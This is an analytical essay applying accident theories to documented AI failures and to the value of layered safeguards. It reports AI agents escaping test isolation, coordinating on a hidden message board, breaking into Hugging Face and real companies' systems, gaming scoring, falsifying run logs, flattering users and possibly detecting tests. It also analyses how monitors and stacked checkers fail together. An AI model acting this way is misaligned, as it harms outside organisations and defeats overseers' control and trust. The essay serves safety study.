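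A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model, while a fault from ordinary training could be more spread out. The auditors also know there may be something to find. On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues let one team train its models specifically to fool the other, and an accidental fault may be less well hidden.

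Sometimes the planted fault hardly appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models for whether they showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their answers to questions meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an untrained model did. Only seven passed. An investigator who finds no fault in one of the other six may have had little to find. This probably affects the main AuditBench results less, because they came from versions of a larger model, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model.

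The biggest limitation is that someone has to think of a fault before planting it, whereas Perrow was worried about faults that nobody has thought of. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides a little evidence about these in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR noted some mild cases of bad behaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed, and thought there might be others. It also warned that a model may detect that it is being tested, which would weaken the results.

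Developers can also check the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, either by reading it themselves or by having another model read it. This reasoning is the closest equivalent in AI to the general indicators that Reason wanted. But Taylor and colleagues note a growing awareness that current monitoring methods are fragile. They designed their game for future models that may not need to write out their reasoning before deciding to underperform. If later models work that way, reading their reasoning will be a less reliable way for auditors to find faults.

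### Accidents from mistaken knowledge

The sociologist John Downer described a kind of accident that neither Perrow nor Reason quite covers. His example was a Boeing 737 that lost a large piece of its roof over Hawaii in 1988. One flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Engineers had believed, with good reason, that a crack in the skin would open a small flap and let the pressure out safely before the crack could spread. They had not expected many tiny cracks to join up.

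Downer called this an "epistemic accident", one that happens because a reasonable belief built into a technology turns out to be false. One false belief is enough to cause it, without interactive complexity or a coincidence of several failures. Inspectors are unlikely to find the weakness beforehand because they share the belief. Downer expected such accidents to be more common in new technologies, where people have less experience to correct their beliefs. The same accident can happen again in every design that relies on the belief, but investigators learn something general from it and can change those designs.

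Reason's idea of latent conditions fits a trained model better than Perrow's theory does in one important respect, because applying it doesn't require anyone to identify which parts of the model failed. Developers release a model because they believe that good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in use, and METR's warning about models that detect tests gives a reason to doubt this belief. The belief that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer could also be wrong. Either mistake would affect every model that developers had approved because of it.

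But Downer's idea applies only when people have good grounds for a belief, and much of the trouble with AI comes from gaps in understanding that people already know about. Williams and Yampolskiy's ratings include a "knowledge gap" between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it. If managers release a model knowing that a test of it is unreliable, the resulting accident comes from their decision, which Reason would rightly call a latent condition.

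### How far does each level meet Perrow's criteria?

A trained model on its own is extremely complex and opaque, but it is not tightly coupled to anything it could harm, so Perrow's theory gives little reason to expect accidents at this level. Reason's assumption that hidden faults can be found holds in part. Auditors with good access find some, especially obvious ones, but miss many others. Downer's account best explains why developers could still be wrong about a model after careful testing.

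Whether an AI product meets both of Perrow's conditions, complex interactions and tight coupling, depends on how it is deployed. An agent that acts in seconds, cannot undo its actions and has nobody watching it meets both, but the same model with a rate limit and a real human check does not. Most of the weaknesses that decide this, such as excessive permissions or an approval step that staff no longer take seriously, are ordinary latent conditions that an inspector can find without looking inside the model.

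Perrow's criteria fit best where many companies' agents interact at high speed, because no one can see the whole system or slow it down. The evidence for this case is thinner, and much of it comes from trading programs. A flaw in a model that many firms share is a different problem from the one Perrow described. If the model simply makes the same mistake everywhere, that is a component failure accident on a very large scale, and the provider may be able to correct it for everyone at once.

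## Which documented AI failures fit which theory?

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of several of their own failures, and outside researchers have examined one of those failures firsthand. We can use these accounts to apply both theories to AI incidents. A determined reader can make almost any accident fit either theory, so it helps to decide which questions to ask before looking at the cases.

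### Five questions for sorting a failure

1. How many failures combined? Perrow's definition needs at least two that affected one another.
2. Had anyone foreseen the combination or warned of it? A warning that nobody acted on favours Reason.
3. Would repairing one known weakness have stopped it? A yes favours Reason.
4. Could staff understand the failure while it was happening? A no favours Perrow.
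5. Did the harm outrun any attempt to intervene? A yes favours Perrow.

The question about repair needs a strict reading because, after any accident, someone can name a repair that would have prevented it. A weakness should count as known only if somebody had noticed it beforehand or an ordinary check would have revealed it. The question about intervention also needs care, because staff may fail to step in even when they have plenty of time. Events that move too fast for anyone to stop are a sign of tight coupling, but an alert that nobody reads is a latent condition.

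Some failures, like Three Mile Island, fit both theories. Where the published facts are not enough to answer a question, the right entry is "cannot tell".

### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

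OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure more fully. OpenAI trains such updates by scoring the model's answers against several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

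Perrow's theory seems a poor fit here, although changes that are harmless alone and harmful together resemble the accidents he describes. His argument depends on there being too many combinations for anyone to check, and OpenAI had only one to check, the finished model. OpenAI examined that model before release but had no release test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and other researchers in the company were studying related problems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models had an entire section against sycophancy.

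Two other safeguards gave conflicting results. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was badly suited to catching the fault because it measured what users liked, which the new reward signal also favoured. Users' taste for agreeable answers could distort both, so this looks like a common-mode failure. The other safeguard was a group of expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had seemed to like it, and later called that the wrong decision.

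By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about a day. The company could not take back advice that users had already acted on, but it otherwise had enough slack to recover.

Reason's account fits this case better. A test for sycophancy would probably have stopped the release if a bad result could have blocked it, but OpenAI had been using its tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress.

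### Three bugs at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run the company's Claude models, each of which made some answers worse in the summer of 2025. The harm was less obvious, but the faults were much harder to diagnose.

The first fault, from 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers. A second fault, from 25 August, occasionally put stray characters into answers, such as Thai script in a reply to an English question.

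The third problem went back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word. They added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after fixing what they believed was the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. This fault came and went with unrelated circumstances, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

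James Reason would have approved of the engineers' approach, since they looked for the cause of a symptom. They found a real cause, but fixing it exposed another cause. The revised cooling instructions after Three Mile Island had surprised the nuclear industry similarly.

Each of the three faults could do harm on its own, so by Perrow's definition they were mostly separate component failures that happened to overlap. Their symptoms did combine. Different users saw different problems, many saw none, and the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not at first connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) noted that outside engineers saw this as a large part of the difficulty.

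Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. The low rate must also have made the problem harder to detect, since if 0.8 per cent of requests are affected, a random sample of 100 has about a 45 per cent chance of containing none. Privacy rules, themselves a safeguard, slowed the search for the problem by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

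The faults lasted for days or weeks, so Anthropic had time to respond, and it could reverse each change once it knew which one was responsible. That places the service with universities on Perrow's chart, as complex but loosely coupled. Perrow's theory explains the confusion well, while Reason's explains why it lasted so long. Anthropic relied on tests that were too crude and had no good way to match complaints to recent changes.

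### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each AI agent worked on a separate task on computers that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal software service, then reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

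METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes it much as Perrow might, as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which some tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned goals. The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 per cent of the test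 but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The weeks before the breach fit Reason better. An agent left the first note on 12 May, during training. Late that month an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. By 5 July the agents had overloaded the software service, and responders discovered that the agents had also gained administrator-level control of it. Staff closed the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents set up a new message board by a different method and got back onto the internet.

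The break-in came 60 days after the first note, a short incubation period in Turner's sense. As at Eastern Air Lines, different people knew different parts of what was happening. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know that the message board existed or see why it mattered. The company did not connect its agents with the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

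OpenAI made several repairs on 5 and 6 July, but they did not hold. Reason would have said that these repairs dealt with tokens, the particular gaps that agents had used. The underlying type was persistent agents working on impossible tasks with nobody watching them. OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company tuned its monitors to this kind of behaviour during the investigation, so the early July version might have done worse.

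Hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours of its first success. Only this last stage moved too fast for staff to stop, and they had already had at least two clear chances to stop the test. The breach fits both theories. Its failures interacted in ways nobody had predicted, as Perrow's definition requires, but it does not meet his later condition that everyone must have tried very hard to be safe.

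### Security tests with an open internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, belonging to three incidents, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. In each test, a model was supposed to attack a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment Anthropic was using.

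In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. A model attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real.

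An ordinary test of the connection before the exercise would have revealed the open path and prevented all this. Reading the records of finished runs would have been a much weaker safeguard, because a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six bad runs among 141,006. This supports Reason's advice to inspect conditions rather than individual acts.

The false statement about internet access worked rather like the indicator light at Three Mile Island. It led the models to treat signs of the real world as part of the exercise. In its reasoning, one model took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged them. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around a model) than to a failure in the models' values. That conclusion is fair for the open connection but less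 convincing for the four runs against the real company, because in each one the model eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on.

Other developers had the same problem. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. OpenAI's case appears to be separate from the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own test environment. Meta said a configuration error by the testing firm gave its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. Because these rival companies used the same contractor, they were exposed to a common-mode failure.

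Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sealed environment. A critic named Woodward complained to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the firm was blurring a distinction: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." In Reason's terms, he was separating a type of failure from its tokens, the individual incidents. He was right to do so, because a firm that counts one incident may investigate only one. Irregular's published account examined only the case involving the shared company name.

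### The four cases side by side

The table starts each case at the earliest relevant event that the developer reported.

| Question | GPT-4o update | Anthropic's bugs | Hugging Face breach | Misconfigured tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many failures combined? | Several training changes, plus a missing test | Three, mostly separate | Many, and they interacted | One main failure, plus poor monitoring |
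| Foreseen or warned of? | The risk was, the combination was not | Cannot tell | Partly, with warnings from late May | Cannot tell |
| Would one known repair have stopped it? | Probably | No, but better tests would have shortened it | Not the repairs OpenAI tried; monitoring might have | Yes |
| Could staff understand it at the time? | Yes, within days | Not for weeks | Only in pieces | Nobody was looking |
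| Did it outrun intervention? | No | No | Only in its last stage | No |
| Better fit | Reason | Both | Both | Reason |

Perrow's theory is not clearly the better fit for any of these cases. That is a poor result for the theory, but none of the cases tested it fully. Only the Hugging Face breach came close to combining complexity with tight coupling, and it was also the only case in which many agents affected one another.

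### Faults that act with a purpose

Perrow and Reason both described faults that had no purpose, such as the oil leak on the Mississippi tanker. The OpenAI agents had a purpose in the limited sense that they kept trying different ways to reach a set result, whatever goes on inside them. Their behaviour was not random, and Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random.

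This makes defence in depth more likely to fail. In the earlier example, four independent safeguards all failed by chance once in 10,000 times. Suppose instead that an agent can try each safeguard 20 times, with a one-in-ten chance at each attempt, and can keep whatever progress it makes. It has about an 88 per cent chance of getting past any one safeguard and about a 60 per cent chance of getting past all four. The weakest assumption in this calculation is that nobody notices the failed attempts. There would be dozens, which would give a monitor far more to detect than a random fault would.

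Perrow's argument about combinations is stronger here, because agents that search can find a dangerous combination much sooner than chance would produce one. OpenAI similarly warns that agents can join weaknesses into paths "that may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

Reason's theory better explains where the purpose came from. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, asked to recreate a program, obtained the original, copied it and received a high score. A reward that encourages the wrong behaviour is a latent condition that developers can look for before an accident.

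People also commit violations to finish a job, as the operators at Chernobyl did. Many of the OpenAI agents behaved comparably, recognising in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joining in anyway. A few refused. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. So the agents were trying to pass a test rather than do harm, and the harm came from how they went about it.

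Even that aim is unclear. OpenAI says that a main cause was agents looking for solutions online. METR found that the agents seemed to be looking more for information about the scoring program than for answers. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. An inspector who had considered beforehand what an agent could gain by attacking Hugging Face would have found nothing and ruled out the attack.

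The agents also damaged the evidence. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the run records it examined, though the affected runs were all apparently small trials. When the agents gave a motive in their reasoning, it was to deceive the scoring program, not people. But Reason's remedy still depends on managers getting accurate information, and neither he nor Perrow considered equipment that would rewrite its own logs to get a better score.

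Both theories need help here from computer security, whose specialists have always assumed an opponent who looks for gaps. Reason's advice to reduce the number of weaknesses still applies, though the benefit is less certain than in an ordinary plant. Removing half the gaps makes them much less likely to line up by chance, but it may only delay an agent that can keep searching, as OpenAI's repairs in early July did.

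### How far can these verdicts be trusted?

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the evidence about their own failures. Some of their admissions are embarrassing, which makes them easier to believe, but the companies also chose how to word them. OpenAI published two accounts of the Hugging Face breach on the same day. In the public summary, it wrote that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have". "Should" suggests a management failure, as Reason would expect, while "could" is also compatible with Perrow's theory.

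METR's investigation is a valuable but partial check. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand full records. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, although METR says it noted any removal that was important to its conclusions. The scope excluded the events in training, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's own response. Independent researchers have therefore confirmed much of the evidence about how the agents interacted, which bears on Perrow's theory, but little of the evidence about missed warnings, which bears on Reason's. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

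Four well-documented cases cannot show how common each kind of failure is. Public incident databases might, but so far they contain little information. The one Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed in 2021 held 92 incidents and did not list who or what had caused each one, so they worked that out themselves. Eight involved some malicious intent. The AI itself could be seen as the malicious party in only two: a video game opponent that exploited a bug to overpower human players, and rival programs that kept undoing each other's edits on Wikipedia.

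Later records can be just as hard to use. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents whose summaries are partly AI-generated. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers Anthropic's three incidents, and OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) covers Irregular's tests of models from three companies, including Anthropic. A count of entries would apparently include Anthropic's cases twice and differ from a count of break-ins. The first entry also attributes the break-ins to a malfunction of the models, although Anthropic said the models had mostly done what the test required.

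A database also omits incidents that nobody notices or reports. Anthropic looked for its incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta's disclosure followed, and METR has now documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. These incidents are enough to show that the Hugging Face breach was not an isolated event, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many runs went well.

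The verdict also depends on the date from which an inquiry starts. Someone who starts the Hugging Face story on 8 July, when the agents set up their new message board, sees a surprising combination of failures that overwhelmed a newly repaired system, much as Perrow would describe it. An inquiry that starts on 27 June also includes an alert that staff judged too mildly. One that starts in May includes a team that had already seen the agents misbehaving, and one that starts with the training includes rewards for the wrong conduct. Each earlier start adds people who could have acted, so the findings of a longer inquiry will nearly always support Reason's theory. METR's agreed period began on 26 June. Verdicts would be more trustworthy if investigators chose the starting date before they knew what it would include, but that is rarely possible after an accident.

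## When does another safeguard help, and when does it add risk?

After an accident, most organisations add a safeguard, such as an alarm, a rule, a second signature or, in an AI company, a filter or a monitor. A safeguard is worth adding if it removes more risk than it creates. Reason and Perrow both recognised that safeguards can add risk, but they disagreed about what an organisation should try first.

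### What each theory advises

Reason wanted organisations to find latent conditions before an accident and to repair the general type of weakness instead of one instance. Because some unsafe acts will happen anyway, he also wanted "a variety of defences", both physical and psychological. He used "psychological" to mean procedures that help people notice and recover from their errors, and he thought organisations had made little use of these.

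Perrow's theory leads to a different list, which SINTEF's researchers give in this order:

1. If the system is complex, reduce the complexity.
2. If it is tightly coupled, loosen the coupling.
3. If the complexity has to stay, let the people closest to the work make decisions.
4. If the tight coupling has to stay, centralise decisions.
5. If the system could cause a catastrophe and none of this is possible, abandon it.

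A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs centralised and decentralised decisions at once, which Perrow doubted anyone could provide. On this view, its owner can simplify it, loosen the coupling or give it up, but adding a safeguard is not one of the options.

Reason did not favour endless layers of defence either. In 1997 he described how English foot soldiers at Agincourt in 1415 killed French knights who had fallen from their horses and could not get up from the mud because their armour was so heavy.

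The case for another safeguard is strongest when a single mistake could kill someone. Norway's railway inspectorate requires that no single technical failure or human error lead to deaths or serious injuries. The line at Åsta, which had no working automatic brakes, did not meet that standard. A new safeguard is harder to judge in a system that already has several.

### The Fermi reactor

The Enrico Fermi nuclear plant in Michigan used liquid sodium to cool its reactor. According to Lochbaum's *Meltdown Proof* (2013), the designers wanted to prepare for a complete loss of coolant flow, in which the core would melt and fall to the bottom of the reactor vessel. A steel cone there directed the incoming sodium up into the core. Late in construction, engineers screwed zirconium plates onto the cone. Zirconium melts at a higher temperature than steel, and they expected the plates to spread out the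 molten fuel so it could cool.

Two pieces of plate broke away, probably because the flowing sodium forced them off their screws, and one ended up against the underside of the core. In June 1966, workers noticed that the sodium leaving some fuel bundles was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than expected. By August, some readings were 40 to 47 per cent above the rest. They shut the reactor down and rearranged the bundles. Lochbaum calls this trial and error, but Touran (2022), an engineer, says the workers suspected a blockage and were investigating it.

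On 5 October they raised the reactor's power, to 50 per cent according to Lochbaum and about 30 per cent according to Touran. The loose plate was blocking about 97 per cent of the coolant to two fuel bundles, and both partly melted. Lochbaum reports that workers cleaned up the reactor and restarted it several years later, although Dulac and colleagues wrote that the accident permanently disabled it.

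Engineers eventually concluded that a complete loss of flow was impossible, so the plates had given the plant a new way to fail without protecting it against anything.

Perrow's theory fits the physical cause, since the plates were close enough to the coolant's path to affect it in a way nobody had planned. But the danger was foreseeable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* argues that the designers could have avoided the meltdown by asking what would happen if a plate broke loose. Reason would also have pointed to the high temperatures that summer, which gave staff about four months to find the cause. The accident shows why designers should examine a safeguard before installing it, but it doesn't justify rejecting safeguards in general.

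### How safeguards cause harm

The zirconium plates did harm through an unplanned interaction. Other safeguards add interactions less dramatically. An automatic device needs maintenance, and each maintenance job is another chance to make a mistake. Written procedures can have a similar effect. SINTEF's researchers note that a new procedure is a quick and cheap response to a problem, so procedures pile up until staff cannot find all the ones that apply to a job. Some will conflict with getting the work done, so staff quietly break them, and the written rules gradually stop matching what people do.

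A safeguard can also hide the state of the system, as the new indicator light did at Three Mile Island. Automatic controls add risk more slowly, because operators who rarely run a process by hand lose the practice they will need if the controls fail. But operators can also learn from safeguards. When one shuts a plant down unnecessarily, they practise skills they seldom use and find out whether the emergency valves work.

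Several safeguards may depend on the same thing. A power cut can disable alarms, pumps and automatic doors at once, and poor maintenance may have ruined the backup supply.

Perrow credited Scott Sagan with exploring why system accidents so often involve backup parts and safety devices. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) applies the idea to guards at nuclear sites. American officials rushed to deploy more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan thought leaders had a political reason to do this because people expect visible action after a disaster, but he warned that the extra guards could increase the danger.

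He gave three reasons. The first, in a passage quoted by the website Farnam Street, was that "adding extra components can inadvertently create a catastrophic common-mode error". Each new guard, for example, is another person who might help thieves from the inside. The second was social shirking, in which people take less care because they assume someone else will catch a problem. The third was overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel better protected.

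Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an effect is possible, but not how often it happens at real plants. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, suggested other ways extra guards could do harm and cited interviews indicating that these had occurred at some American plants. He still thought the arguments showed only a need for careful planning, and that more guards might bring a substantial benefit.

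### What is a third layer worth?

Suppose an AI company has a filter that misses 1 harmful request in 100, and adds a second, equally good filter. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 1 harmful request in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each filter's misses come from a shared cause, such as a kind of request that neither designer thought of. Both filters then miss the same 10 requests in 10,000. Each filter also misses 0.9 per cent of requests independently, and these misses coincide in about 0.8 requests in 10,000 (0.009 × 0.009 × 10,000). In total, about 10.8 requests in 10,000 get past both filters, nearly eleven times as many as when their misses were unrelated.

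A third filter with the same weakness catches almost all the cases that the first two miss by chance, but none of those they miss because of the shared weakness, so the total falls only to about 10.0. If each filter also introduces a fault that causes harm in 1 in 10,000 cases, adding the third slightly increases overall harm.

| Number of filters | Unrelated mistakes | A tenth of mistakes shared | Same, plus a new fault from each filter |
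|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| 2 | 1 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 13.0 |

*Harmful outcomes per 10,000 requests*

The second filter is well worth adding in every column. The third is worth adding only if its own faults cause harm in fewer than about 0.8 cases in 10,000. That may be easy to achieve for a filter that only reads text, but harder for a monitor that can stop or reverse an agent's work.

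The company has better options than a third filter of the same kind. Halving the shared cause would reduce the total from 12.8 to about 7.8. Adding a third filter that did not have the shared weakness, and that missed only 1 in 100 of the requests that got past the other two, would instead reduce the total to about 3.1.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how much the answer depends on shared causes of failure. It compares one safety technique that fails 1 time in 100 with ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are unrelated, all ten techniques will fail together once in 10 billion times. But if a tenth of the failures share a cause, all ten will fail together about 1 time in 100, which is no better than the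 single technique.

### Do AI checkers miss the same things?

The most direct measurement comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested ways of checking an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a checker should have blocked. One checker was a set of 174 fixed rules that searched the text of an action for dangerous patterns, and the other four were AI models.

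Two of the models, both made by Anthropic, each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions they should have blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated, about 1.1 per cent of those actions would have been missed by both models, but the actual figure was 5.2 per cent. The fixed rules missed more on their own, 13.4 per cent. Yet the rules and one of those models both missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

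Yang converts such results into the number of unrelated layers that would perform equally well. To do this, Yang divides the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. For the two Anthropic models this is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second model added roughly a third of a layer. The rules and one model together were equivalent to about 2.1 unrelated layers.

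A third Anthropic model added even less. By itself it missed 17 per cent of the dangerous actions, so if its mistakes had been unrelated to the others', it would have cut the number that got through from 29 to about 5. The number fell only to 26. Using models from different developers did not help much either.

A checker's own accuracy was a poor guide to its value. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule set missed a fifth fewer actions, but it caught no more of the actions that a group of three AI models had let through. A company already using those models could pay for this improvement and be no safer.

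Using different kinds of safeguard is also not enough. The rules missed 53 per cent of one collection of actions, which came from areas such as cloud computing that the ordinary rules did not cover. Yang did not prove that the rules and the models fail independently, and did not test them against an attacker who adjusted the actions to get past them. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The attacker can also put text in the action to manipulate an AI checker, but this would not work on fixed rules, so combining the two still has an advantage.

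### Shared mistakes in other kinds of work

Ordinary software had the same problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson on separately written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, and more often than engineers had hoped, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. The paper also describes a recent study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which 12 AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their mistakes had been unrelated.

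*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared models' answers to large sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. In one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four options, random wrong answers would match only a third of the time. More accurate models made more closely correlated errors. If a company uses the best available models for both acting and checking, their errors may therefore overlap more, although the two models could still make fewer mistakes in total.

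Models' errors are even more closely related in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models from different developers on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors with an average correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging those of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

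How a company combines the models' answers matters too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent of questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right. A safety check can instead block an action whenever any model objects. This lets a single correct model stop the action, but it also produces more false alarms.

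Some evidence favours mixing models. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, in fresh sessions, found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer. The same-model reviews also have no surviving raw output, and the 56.7 per cent came from one of the more favourable pairings of runs.

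These studies mostly measure whether two checkers make the same mistakes. When one model family both acts and checks, the checker may also share the misunderstanding that led to the harmful action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Yang's test could not measure this, because the actions came from prepared collections, not from the models that judged them.

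### Does human review solve the problem?

A person and a language model are very different checkers, so their mistakes should be less alike, but they can still share weaknesses. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that human readers and AI models both had more trouble noticing a missing step in an argument than a contradiction. The models caught 31 per cent of the missing steps when asked a general question, but 79 per cent when given a list of error types to look for. Improving the instructions may therefore take less effort than adding another layer.

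Some layers depend on human review. One of the models in Yang's test often answered "review", meaning that a person should decide. The model missed 1.4 per cent of the dangerous actions if all those cases count as caught, but 9.8 per cent if nobody is available to review them and the actions go ahead.

Each additional checker also gives the reviewers more to read. One of the Anthropic models raised a false alarm on 18 of 379 harmless actions. At that rate, an agent that took 10,000 harmless actions a day would produce about 475 false alarms, which would take about four hours to review at 30 seconds each. Yang's test actions were probably harder to judge than everyday ones, so a company might see fewer false alarms, but several checkers together would produce more.

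This workload makes social shirking more likely. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of false alarms may start approving everything, and the people who run the agent may relax because a reviewer is there. Managers may also overcompensate by giving the agent access to more systems because they believe the new checks have made it safe.

### The laboratories' responses in 2026

AI laboratories had to make these choices after their agents broke into outside systems that summer. A laboratory in that position can respond in four ways: repair, decoupling, simplification and abstention, which means not doing something at all.

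On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic reported that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused much more of its work on its most capable models, after an agent in training got past a network filter. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

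The laboratories also widened their monitoring and proposed safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Response | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
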